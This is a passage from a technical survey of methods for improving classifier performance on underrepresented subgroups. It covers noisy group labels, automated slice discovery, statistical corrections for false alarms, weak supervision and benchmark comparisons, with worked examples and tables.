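Jo and colleagues do better by comparing the training images with a validation set that has correct class and group labels. Within each class, they give more weight to images whose features resemble those of the rare groups in that set. WGA was still 85.3% with 30% of all labels flipped, and 78.3% with 60% of the labels in the rare groups flipped. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a small, clean set with group labels, and gave mislabelled minority examples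 weights close to zero. Both methods handle noise well, but they need some of the group labels that a model's mistakes were meant to replace.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) limits the damage from mislabelled images differently, by allowing extra weight only for groups that a simple rule can describe. Such a rule can pick out waterbirds on land but not a random scattering of mislabelled images. On Waterbirds and CelebA with added noise, the method clearly outperformed JTT.

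### When the minority is easy, or the easy feature is right

If a rare group is easy to learn, the first network makes few mistakes on it. On the handwritten digits, where ERM already did well on the rare 8s, neural classification trees brought no improvement and JTT reached only 92.2%. Missing a group the network already handles well does little harm in itself, but the extra weight then goes to other examples. In tests by Garg and colleagues, JTT lowered the overall AUC from 0.957 to 0.892 on the skin-lesion photographs, which include the difficult biopsy cases.

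A more serious failure occurs when the first network has learned the right feature. Its mistakes then point to examples where that feature fails, and refitting trains the new network to rely on it less. Creager and colleagues showed this with coloured digits by varying the share of wrong training labels. When more than 20% were wrong, colour predicted the label better than shape did, and EIIL trained the new network to ignore colour. When fewer than 10% were wrong, ERM learned the shapes by itself and EIIL failed.

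Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on four versions of this task. In each version, both shape and colour matched the label in most training images, but only one of the two remained reliable in the test images. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| Match with the label in training | Reliable feature | ERM | XRM with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37 | 71 |
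| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85 | 57 |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67 | 82 |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75 | 40 |

XRM helped when shape was the reliable feature and hurt when colour was. No algorithm could tell the first two rows apart by their training data, or the last two. Choosing between ERM and XRM therefore requires knowledge from outside the training set, such as a doctor's knowledge of why an X-ray shows a chest drain.

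## Are automatically discovered error groups real and understandable?

A doctor can judge whether a chest drain is a sensible clue only after somebody has noticed that the model relies on it. Pseudo-groups built from a model's mistakes have no description, so a person must work out what their members have in common. Slice discovery methods try to make that easier by looking for slices on which the model makes many errors and whose members share something recognisable, such as snow in the background. But a slice may have a high error rate only by chance, or a person may misread it and try to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

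### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

When the data is a table, every slice can have an exact description. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present Slice Finder, which defines slices by attribute values, such as "country = Germany and sex = male". It compares the model's loss on a slice $S$ with its loss on all the remaining examples $S'$. A significance test checks that the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the effect size shows whether it is large enough to matter:

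$$\phi=\sqrt2\,\frac{\bar\ell_S-\bar\ell_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the individual losses. An effect size of 1 means that the averages differ by one standard deviation.

The search starts with single attribute values. It reports the slices that pass both tests and adds another condition to the rest, so the user sees large, simple slices first.

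Chung and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The largest slice they reported was 14,065 married people, with an effect size of 0.58. The next two were husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406), who together are almost the same people. Another was 94 people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103. These descriptions are precise, but a person still has to decide how many separate problems they represent.

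To test the search, Chung and colleagues flipped half the labels in randomly chosen slices and measured how well different methods recovered those slices. Slice Finder did much better than ordinary clustering. On the unaltered data, clusters of similar examples had an average effect size of around zero, so grouping by similarity alone did not locate the errors.

### Finding and naming slices of images

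Photographs seldom come with a table of attributes. Domino, a method by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, gets descriptions from a model trained on images and text together. It has three steps:

1. Convert every image into an embedding, which is a list of features. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, so a photo of a snowy street lies near the phrase "snowy street".
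2. Divide the images into slices with a mixture model that uses the embeddings, the true labels and the classifier's predictions.
3. Describe each slice with the phrase that matches it best.

In the second step, the fit between slice $j$ and an image with embedding $z$, label $y$ and prediction $\hat y$ is proportional to

$$P(S_j)\,P(z\mid S_j)\,P(y\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y\mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

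The setting $\gamma$ controls how much the type of error counts relative to the image's content. Suppose an image fits two slices equally well except that its prediction occurs in 80% of one slice and 20% of the other. With $\gamma=1$, the image is 4 times as likely to belong to the first slice as to the second. With $\gamma=10$, it is about a million times as likely. A high value therefore produces slices with uniform errors, whose images may have little else in common.

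To name a slice, Domino averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding for its most common class. In a slice of birds, this removes what birds generally share and leaves what is unusual about the birds in that slice. Domino then picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands.

Real datasets rarely record every group on which a model fails, so Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases with known weak slices. Some slices were rare, some involved a correlation between the class and another attribute, and some contained wrong labels. The data included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some cases used trained networks, while others used simulated predictions with random errors outside the known slices, so there were probably no other weak slices to find.

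Domino identified the slices in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of mislabelled slices. The correct name was in the top ten about half the time.

Text helped more with naming slices than with finding them. For networks trained on photographs, CLIP embeddings worked no better than those from BiT, the image-only network that had also helped GEORGE on CelebA. Both were nearly 15 points better than the classifier's own features at retrieving members of the true slice. For correlation slices in photographs, sorting images by true and predicted class worked better than the mixture model. Waterbirds and the chest-drain problem both involve correlations, so developers should try this sorting first on such problems.

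### Building slices from predicted concepts

Domino's phrases come from CLIP and may have little to do with why the classifier made a mistake. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "water background", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone.

CB-SLICE changes each predicted concept in turn and keeps the ones that most affect the class prediction. It then clusters the misclassified examples by their scores for these concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both true and predicted concepts. It describes each slice by the concepts that most affect whether an example belongs to it.

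In one Waterbirds slice, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone could not explain the errors. In other slices, such as one of blond men, the model predicted the listed concepts correctly but got the class wrong because the combination was rare. Balancing the training data is a more natural remedy for that kind of error than for a misjudged size.

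The table compares three methods on jointly trained concept bottleneck models. Each cell first gives the percentage of a slice's ten best-fitting examples that belong to the matching known group, then the percentage for the whole slice. The CelebA task here is to tell men from women, and the known groups are women with heavy make-up and blond men.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
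| Waterbirds | 62 / 24 | 18 / 8 | 83 / 76 |
| CelebA | 64 / 53 | 41 / 15 | 84 / 66 |
| MetaShift | 86 / 40 | 84 / 72 | 91 / 86 |

On MetaShift, more than half of Domino's slice comes from outside the group that its best examples show. Those examples look convincing, so a developer who inspects only the top few images would not see this.

CB-SLICE had two advantages in this comparison. It clusters only misclassified examples, which excludes much of the majority. Its concepts also included the attributes that define the known groups, such as the background in Waterbirds. The results show that it can pick out the relevant attribute from a labelled list, which is easier than discovering an unlabelled one. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that missing or noisy concepts may weaken the method.

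### Asking a person to confirm members

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) start with a few examples that a person has already assigned to a slice. An algorithm learns to recognise the slice from these examples, then selects another for the person to label, usually the one it is least certain about. Each new label improves the algorithm's next prediction, and the person labels only the most informative examples.

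They tested this on online comments, using the internal features of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A small neural network trained on 250 of the 12,504 available labels recognised which comments readers had marked "disagree" with 85.8% accuracy. A simpler classifier needed 1,000 labels to reach 83.0%. Slices about women or Christians were easier to recognise, probably because the comments in them share certain words, while "sad" comments remained difficult.

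The approach saves labelling, but somebody must already suspect that the slice exists. The experiments measured how well the algorithm recognised members of the slice, but not whether the language model made more mistakes on them. Accuracy can also be misleading when a slice is small, because an algorithm that excludes every comment would still score well.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

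In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students with some machine-learning experience to interpret slices. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and the slices covered aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, supplied 20 slices each, and the researchers added 20 random samples of the model's mistakes as a baseline.

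Each student saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three students saw each slice. For each slice, they looked at the top 20 images, with the mistakes marked, and described a group on which they thought the model did badly. They also selected the images that fitted their description.

The researchers then gathered images matching each of the 180 descriptions and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for that type of object in general. They found at least 15 images, enough to judge a description, for 136 of them.

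| Source of the slices | Correct descriptions | Images fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino produced significantly more correct descriptions than the baseline. Students found the slices from both tools easier to describe than random mistakes, but ease of description was a poor guide to whether a description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of slices from the two tools.

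Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the tools select for errors. Suppose a model misses the skis in 30 of 100 forest photos and in 30% of all other photos. A tool could collect 20 of the missed forest photos into a slice that looks coherent and has zero accuracy. A student would reasonably conclude that the forest causes the errors, because the slice leaves out the 70 forest photos that the model got right.

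The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two tools, and for 30% they described three different groups. Some of the verdicts on correctness are also uncertain, because an accuracy near 50% measured on 15 images has a standard error of about 13 points, which is large compared with the 20-point threshold.

A developer can guard against such mistakes by collecting images that fit the description, whether or not the model got them right, and testing the model on them. *GH-ESD* (2025) proposes a related check that scores how strongly each image or region matches a description. The description counts as identifying a systematic failure only if errors rise consistently with the score.

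### Slices that look weak by chance

Suppose a model is 90% accurate and its errors are completely random. A developer divides 1,000 examples at random into 50 slices of 20. A slice has an accuracy of 75% or less if it contains at least five errors, which happens with a probability of about 0.043. The expected number of such slices is

$$50\times0.043\approx2.2.$$

About two slices will therefore look at least 15 points worse than average, even though the model has no real problem with them. If the developer tests the model on fresh examples from these slices, its accuracy should return to about 90%. Methods that use the errors to form slices are even more likely to produce false alarms on the data used for the search, because they group mistakes together.

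The Bonferroni correction also helps by setting a stricter threshold for each slice. It divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests, so keeping the overall chance below 5% across 50 slices requires a significance level of 0.001 for each. A slice of 20 examples would then need at least eight errors, or an accuracy of 60% or less, to be flagged. A slice of that size with a true accuracy of 70% would be flagged only 23% of the time.

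Testing on fresh data allows a smaller correction. If the developer picks two suspicious slices from the original data and tests only those on 20 new examples each, the required significance level is 0.025. Six errors in a slice are enough to reach that level, and a slice with a true accuracy of 70% would have at least that many 58% of the time. These new examples can confirm a weakness, but a proposed fix needs a separate test on held-out data.

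*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) combines both precautions for tabular data. It searches one part of the data for slices, defined by combinations of attributes, that have an unusually low AUC, and tests them on another part. For each slice, it draws 1,000 random subsets with the same size and class balance and counts how many have an AUC at least as far from the overall AUC as the slice's. It then applies a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries and remains valid when slices overlap.

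Limiting the share of flags that are false is less strict than trying to avoid every false flag. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that it is strict enough for flagging possible problems, because a false flag does less harm than a false assurance that a group is safe. In one example, the limit is 10%, so about 90% of the flagged groups should have a real disparity of the specified size.

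Slice Finder uses a correction called alpha-investing, which doesn't require the number of tests in advance. It starts with an allowance for false alarms. Each test uses some of the allowance, and each discovery adds some back. Slice Finder tests large slices first, so it uses much of the allowance on the early tests, where Chung and colleagues expect most of the real problems to be.

### Medical groups missing from the metadata

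Bissoto and colleagues used a version of Domino to find groups, or slices, of chest X-rays on which a model performed poorly, and metadata such as age and sex did not reveal these groups. They fitted Domino on validation images and then used it to assign separate test images to slices. In one slice of skin lesions, with 721 benign and 17 malignant cases, the model's accuracy was only 5%, so it must have classified nearly all the benign lesions as malignant. The slice is far too large for this to be chance. The skin-lesion slices matched visible features such as colour and size, but splitting the data by those features alone did not reveal such large performance gaps.

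Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, group X-rays by their mix of coarse and fine detail. They convert each image into spatial frequencies, where low frequencies represent broad areas and high ones represent edges and noise. They then average the strength at each frequency and cluster the resulting profiles.

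AUC varied more across these clusters than across random groups with the same sizes and class proportions, sometimes almost twice as much. This is good evidence that the profiles are related to the model's performance. In one hospital's X-rays, the worst slice for detecting fluid around the lungs had an AUC of 0.645, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for groups defined by age, sex or view.

However, that slice is hard to interpret. Its AUC matches the one Halimi and colleagues report for their outlier group, which pools all clusters with fewer than 10 images. Images in this group have unusual profiles but need not resemble one another. Across three findings and three outside datasets, the model did worse on the outliers than on the full test set in seven of nine comparisons and better in two. The team found no obvious visual or demographic explanation for the differences. A hospital could use such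 a group to decide which X-rays to double-check, but it would not help a developer decide what to collect or label.

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes CAPRA, which starts with attributes that people already understand. It predicts missing metadata, such as age band or image quality, from the image and uses a small set with real metadata to adjust the predicted probabilities. It then gives the most weight to attributes that it can predict reliably and that show large accuracy gaps. On retinal photographs, most of the benefit came from real metadata for 2% to 5% of the images.

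Li and colleagues supplied this information to five refitting methods on retinal, skin and chest images. WGA rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. For example, Just Train Twice's WGA rose from 60.3% to 73.2% on the retinal photographs. The exception was deep feature reweighting on chest X-rays, where WGA fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, also fell, from 89.5% to 81.0%.

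CAPRA's groups are easier to understand because their names come from a list that the developer supplies. The list also limits which groups CAPRA can find. If the developer left out chest drains, CAPRA would not report them as a separate group.

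## How can weak supervision supply group labels?

After a developer names a group, someone still has to identify which training examples belong to it. Having a radiologist check every X-ray for a chest drain is slow and expensive. Weak supervision instead labels data with cheap, noisy sources, usually by combining several of them. For example, one program could search the written reports for "chest tube" and another could look for long, thin shapes in the image, though both will make mistakes.

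### Combining unreliable rules

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) describes a method in which users write labelling functions, short programs that either label an example or abstain. The method estimates how reliable each function is and converts the functions' votes into probabilities. The paper uses it for class labels, but the same calculation works for group membership.

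Suppose a group makes up 5% of the data, and two independent rules each catch 80% of its members and wrongly fire on 10% of other examples. If one rule fires and the developer has no other information, the probability of membership is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.1}\approx0.30.$$

If both fire, it is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.8^2}{0.05\times0.8^2+0.95\times0.1^2}\approx0.77.$$

In a set of 10,000 examples, the two rules would divide the data like this:

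| Rules that fire | Members | Others | Probability of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 320 | 95 | 77% |
| Exactly one | 160 | 1,710 | 8.6% |
| Neither | 20 | 7,695 | 0.3% |

The result depends heavily on how common the group is. The simplest model in *Data Programming* assumes two equally common classes. Under that assumption, one rule firing would give 89% instead of 30%. A developer looking for a rare group therefore has to enter the group's actual share of the data.

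The method can estimate the rules' reliability without any true labels, from how often they agree. Suppose rule $i$ is right with probability $\alpha_i$, for members and others alike, and the rules make independent mistakes. Let $c_{ij}$ be the share of examples on which rules $i$ and $j$ agree minus the share on which they disagree. Then $c_{ij}=(2\alpha_i-1)(2\alpha_j-1)$, and three rules give

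$$(2\alpha_1-1)^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%, the three differences are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The right-hand side is 0.64, so rule 1 is right 90% of the time, provided it is better than chance. The same calculation gives 80% for rule 2 and 70% for rule 3. Data programming handles more rules, and rules that abstain, by searching for the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable.

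Two rules alone do not provide enough information to estimate the rates in the first example, so those rates would have to come from a small labelled sample. A single accuracy figure also describes a rule poorly when the group is rare, because a rule that never fires is 95% accurate if the group makes up 5% of the data.

The independence assumption can fail badly. In the paper on *Snorkel*, a software system for data programming, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) give an example with ten rules. Five always agree with one another and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence estimates that the first five are always right and the other five are no better than chance. Two rules that search the same report for similar phrases could cause a milder version of this error. Snorkel looks for rules that agree too often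 to be independent and includes those correlations in its model.

Estimating the rules' reliability is sometimes unnecessary. On five applications, weighting the rules by their estimated accuracy improved the labels by 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points over a simple majority vote. The weights matter little when most examples get only one vote, because there are few disagreements to settle, or when each example gets a great many votes, because the majority is then usually right.

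### Slice-based learning

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Slice-based Learning*, apply this idea to groups on which a model does badly. The developer writes a slicing function for each one. To find cyclists at night, for example, one function could check how dark an image is and another could run an existing bicycle detector. The functions can be slow or use private records, because the finished model does not need them. It has four parts:

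1. A shared network turns each input into features.
2. For each slice, a membership predictor estimates from the features whether the input belongs to the slice. It learns from the slicing function's output.
3. For each slice, an expert representation adapts the features to that slice. It learns to predict the class from only those examples that the slicing function selects. All the experts share one prediction layer, so what is special about a slice has to go into its representation.
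4. An attention step gives every expert a weight and adds up the weighted representations. A final layer predicts the class from the total.

One additional expert covers all the data. If $q_i$ is the membership score for slice $i$ and $p_i$ is the expert's score for the class, the weights are

$$a_i=\frac{e^{\,q_i+|p_i|}}{\sum_j e^{\,q_j+|p_j|}}.$$

Suppose the night-cyclist expert has a membership score of 2 and a class score of 3, and the general expert has scores of 3 and −1. Ignoring signs, the totals are 5 and 4, so the night-cyclist expert gets 73% of the weight. A confident expert can thus get a large weight even when the example may not belong to its slice. Chen and colleagues tested other weightings on artificial data with four slices. Using both scores gave the best overall result, 82.7, against 78.1 for membership alone and 79.3 for confidence alone.

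They then compared the method with alternatives on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and detecting cyclists in video (CyDet). The alternatives included a mixture of experts, in which each slice has its own complete network, and manual reweighting, for which the team tried several larger weights for the weak slices. CoLA uses a correlation between predictions and labels. RTE and CyDet use the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. The table gives the overall score on a scale up to 100, followed by the average change on the slices.

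| Method | CoLA | RTE | CyDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.8 | 67.0 | 39.4 |
| Manual reweighting | 57.9 / +0.4 | 69.4 / +4.2 | 36.9 / −1.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 57.2 / +1.3 | 69.2 / +3.9 | Ran out of memory |
| Slice-based learning | 58.3 / +2.5 | 69.5 / +4.6 | 40.9 / +2.3 |

Slice-based learning's largest gains on a single slice were 19.0 points on CoLA, 10.9 on RTE and 15.6 on CyDet. The mixture of experts did about as well on its best slices, but it adds a whole network for each slice, whereas slice-based learning makes the model 5% to 7% larger.

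The evidence that overall scores improved is weak. The gains on CoLA and CyDet are smaller than the variation between training runs, and manual reweighting did almost as well on RTE. The paper's abstract gives an overall gain of 4.6 points, but in the results that figure is the average gain on the RTE slices, and the overall gain on RTE was 2.5. The slice results are also uncertain, since the RTE test set has only 275 sentence pairs and the largest of several noisy gains tends to be an overestimate. Still, the method did not lower the overall score on any task.

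### Spreading a few true labels

A developer can give a few examples group labels by hand and train a model to label the rest, instead of writing rules. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) trains a group predictor on the labelled examples, then uses its predictions as the groups for group DRO. The predictor also uses the class label, so for a blond person it only has to choose between "blond man" and "blond woman". Without the class label, the final WGA often fell by 10 points or more.

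With 32 labelled training examples from each group and another 32 for validation, worst-group accuracy was 89.6% on Waterbirds and 83.8% on CelebA. Group DRO with every group label reached 90.9% and 89.3%. Labelling would take more work in practice than these figures suggest, because the researchers already knew which group each example belonged to when they drew the 32. Only about 6% of the blond people in CelebA are men, so a developer would have to look through roughly 560 blond people to find 32 men. On Waterbirds, 32 is more than half of all the training images of waterbirds on land.

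*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called SSA at about the same time. Its predictor learns from a random sample of labelled examples and from its own confident guesses on unlabelled ones. When a group is rare, too few of those guesses may come from it. With one confidence threshold for all groups on CelebA, the predictor trained on 45,897 guesses for non-blond women and only 712 for blond men. SSA therefore sets a stricter threshold for larger groups, so that each group contributes about the same number of examples. Blond men then made up 29.5% of the examples, instead of 0.68%.

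| Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, 5% of the validation set | 87.1 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 69.5 |
| SSA, whole validation set | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO, training and validation sets | 89.2 | 88.5 | 76.6 | 69.1 |

The CelebA result in the first row comes from 993 labelled images, only eight of which showed blond men. Just Train Twice, which uses group labels only for tuning, dropped to 76.0% on Waterbirds with the same 5%.

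Both methods treat the predicted group as certain. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keep the probabilities. If an image shows both a beach and the sea, it can count 60% towards one group and 40% towards the other. Let $Q_{ig}$ be the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, and $\ell_i$ its loss. The group's loss is then

$$L_g=\frac{\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i Q_{ig}}.$$

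With group labels for 5% of the validation set, this raised worst-group accuracy from 87.5%, the result on both datasets when using the most likely group, to 89.2% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA. There was no gain when the predictor was trained by semi-supervised learning on the whole CelebA validation set.

Guessing a person's sex or race may itself be unacceptable, particularly if that person chose not to disclose it. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, therefore avoid estimating the true groups. They consider every assignment $\hat g$ that matches the known labels and roughly matches the known size of each group. Training then minimises the loss under the worst of them:

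$$\min_\theta\max_{\hat g}\max_q\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta;\hat g).$$

If the true assignment is among those considered, the true worst-group loss cannot be higher than the highest worst-group loss across those assignments. In practice, the worst assignment puts the examples with the highest losses into small groups that already have a high weight. For example, if such a group makes up a fifth of ten unlabelled examples, the method would fill it with the two that have the highest losses, regardless of their true groups.

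This caution lowers accuracy considerably. With group labels for about a tenth of Waterbirds, including only five examples from the smallest group, the method reached 65% accuracy on the minority group, compared with 60% for ERM and 83% for group DRO with all the labels. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 49%, 45% and 80%. The method is mainly of interest where guessing is ruled out.

### Group labels from pretrained models

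Models trained on images and text can often recognise an attribute from its name, without labelled examples. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to compare each Waterbirds image with phrases such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water", and took the closer match as the background label. The table shows the accuracy of each method's labels, in per cent, for the group where that method did worst.

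| Source of the labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of features | 17.9 | 62.4 | 13.3 |
| A model's mistakes | 16.1 | 16.5 | 40.3 |
| CLIP and a phrase | 72.0 | 97.1 | 85.3 |

CLIP identified men and women almost perfectly but mislabelled 28% of one Waterbirds group. Some of those images may be ambiguous, since a photograph of a lake can include a lot of shore.

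Jiang and colleagues then tuned the text that CLIP uses to represent each class, giving more weight to small groups and to those with many errors. WGA was 86.5% on Waterbirds and 88.4% on CelebA, compared with 58.4% and 23.9% for ordinary tuning and 87.4% and 88.9% for group DRO with true labels. Ghosal and Li measured the effect of labelling errors more directly by running group DRO with both true labels and labels from a pretrained model. The pretrained model's labels lowered WGA from 90.7% to 87.6% on Waterbirds and from 88.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Keeping that model's probabilities instead of converting them to labels recovered more than half of the loss on Waterbirds.

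In these experiments, the researchers already knew which attribute to name. *LADDER* (2024) uses a language model to suggest attributes that might explain a classifier's errors, and reports higher WGA than other slice discovery methods. *SPELUNKA* (2026) instead finds attributes in image captions. One model captions each image, a second extracts the objects, descriptions and settings, and a clustering step merges synonyms such as "TV" and "television". Each image gets a label for everything its caption mentions. This can find attributes nobody thought of, but if a caption omits the background, the image gets no label for it, even when the background is clearly visible.

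Human annotators miss cases too. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) studies labelling text in several languages by attributes of the speaker, such as being vegetarian. An expert rechecked examples on which people and a language model disagreed. On these examples, the original human labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but their recall was often only about 0.5, and the model had correctly found some of the cases they missed. Recall would probably be higher on ordinary examples, because the expert looked only at disagreements. Still, a developer who treats routine human labels as the truth may count some of a model's correct labels as errors.

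### Missed members and false members

A group label can be wrong in two ways, which affect the refit differently. Suppose there are two classes, each with 5,000 examples, 250 of them from a minority group. The developer subsamples so that all four labelled groups are the same size, which would make each true group a quarter of the data if the labels were correct. The next table shows the effect of random labelling errors in both classes.

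| Labelling errors | Examples labelled as minority, per class | True members among them | Real share of each minority group after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 250 | 25% |
| Half the members missed | 125 | 125 | 26% |
| 10% of the others wrongly included | 725 | 250 | 9% |
| 10% of all labels flipped | 700 | 225 | 8% |

Missing some members of a rare group leaves less data but barely affects the balance between groups. Wrongly labeling other examples as members ruins the balance, because even a small share of a large group can outnumber a rare one. With the two rules at the start of this section, if the developer counts an example as a member only when both rules fire, and takes an equal number from the remaining examples, true members make up about 39% of the resulting sample. Counting an example as a member when either rule fires catches 96% of true members instead of 64%,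 but reduces their share of the sample to 11%.

This favours strict rules for refitting, as long as enough examples remain and the missed members resemble the ones found. But a rule for finding undrained pneumothoraces might catch only the large, obvious ones, and the refitted model would then get little training on the small ones. If the developer used the same rule to label the test set, the problem would not show up in the measured WGA.

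Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, randomly flipped labels for the second attribute but left the class labels correct. In a simplified model with unlimited data, they proved that this noise lowers WGA equally for subsampling and reweighting, and that WGA falls steadily to the level of ERM as the share of flipped labels approaches half. In last-layer retraining on CelebA, flipping 10% of the labels was enough to make both methods worse than one that ignored group labels and gave extra weight to a simple model's mistakes. On Waterbirds, even heavy noise did little harm, because they retrained on its balanced validation images.

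They conclude that a developer who doubts the group labels in the training data should ignore them. The results from BARACK and SSA suggest that this advice is too strong for group DRO. With 5% of the validation set labelled, SSA's predictor correctly identified 75.7% of blond men and 92.7% of blond women. At those rates, it would label about 2,720 CelebA training images as blond men, and only 39% of those labels would be correct. Worst-group accuracy still reached 86.7%, compared with 53.7% for GEORGE's clusters, in which 14% of the images were blond men.

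One possible reason is that group DRO adjusts its weights during training. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for true members and 0.1 for false ones. A group with 39% true members then has an average loss of about 0.84, which is high enough for group DRO to give it extra weight. With 14% true members, the average is 0.37. Subsampling sets the balance once, from the labels alone, and cannot correct it during training. SSA also had true group labels for validation and GEORGE did not, so the purity of the groups may explain only part of the difference.

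## Do the gains hold outside the standard benchmarks?

Most of the results so far come from four datasets. In Waterbirds and CelebA, a single strong shortcut causes many of the errors, but models for patient records or tables may fail for other reasons. Yang and colleagues therefore compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, training more than 10,000 models. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the best one and reran it with three random seeds.

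### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues divide each input into core features $x_c$, such as the appearance of the lungs, and an attribute $a$, such as a chest drain. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label $y$ as

$$P(y\mid x_c,a)=\frac{P(x_c\mid y)}{P(x_c)}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_c)}{P(a\mid x_c)}\cdot P(y).$$

They assume that the first factor stays the same between training and use, so problems come from changes in the attribute factor or in the class frequency, $P(y)$.

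Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumothorax, judging by the lungs alone. Among training patients whose lungs look like this, 80% of those with pneumothorax have a drain, compared with 20% of the whole group. Seeing a drain therefore raises the probability to 80% (20% × 0.8/0.2), and seeing no drain lowers it to 5% (20% × 0.2/0.8). In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the correct probability is still 20%, but a model that has learned the training pattern gives 5%.

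Besides spurious correlation, the benchmark covers three other kinds of shift:

- Attribute imbalance: some values of an attribute are much rarer than others in training, even if the classes are equally common.
- Class imbalance: some classes are much rarer than others in training.
- Unseen attributes: some values of an attribute occur in use but never in training.

Many of the datasets combine several kinds. The table shows worst-group accuracy (WGA) in per cent when no group labels were available for training or validation. Without these labels, group DRO treats each class as a group, and deep feature reweighting balances only the classes. Yang and colleagues chose each model by its accuracy on the worst class, which lowered accuracy only slightly compared with using group labels.

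| Dataset | Kinds of shift | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious, attribute, class | 69.1 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | Spurious, class | 57.6 | 48.3 | 68.3 | 73.7 |
| MetaShift | Spurious | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | Spurious, attribute, class | 50.1 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Attribute, class | 41.7 | 60.4 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
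| CivilComments | Attribute, class | 63.2 | 51.0 | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | Class | 80.4 | 83.8 | 83.7 | 80.2 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute | 66.4 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 63.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 67.1 |
| NICO++ (photographs) | Attribute, class, unseen | 35.0 | 30.6 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| ImageNetBG (photographs) | Unseen | 76.8 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.4 |
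| Living17 (photographs) | Unseen | 27.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 26.3 |
| Average | | 59.9 | 60.1 | 64.5 | 66.2 |

Deep feature reweighting beat ERM by 6.3 points on average, but more than nine tenths of that gain came from CheXpert, Waterbirds and CelebA, and its lead on the other nine datasets averaged only 0.7 points. The Waterbirds gain is probably partly due to that dataset's balanced validation images. On CheXpert, sampling both classes equally often was enough to raise worst-group accuracy to 74.3%, so the more elaborate methods added very little. Just Train Twice's tiny average gain comes entirely from CheXpert, and without that dataset it falls 1.5 points behind ERM.

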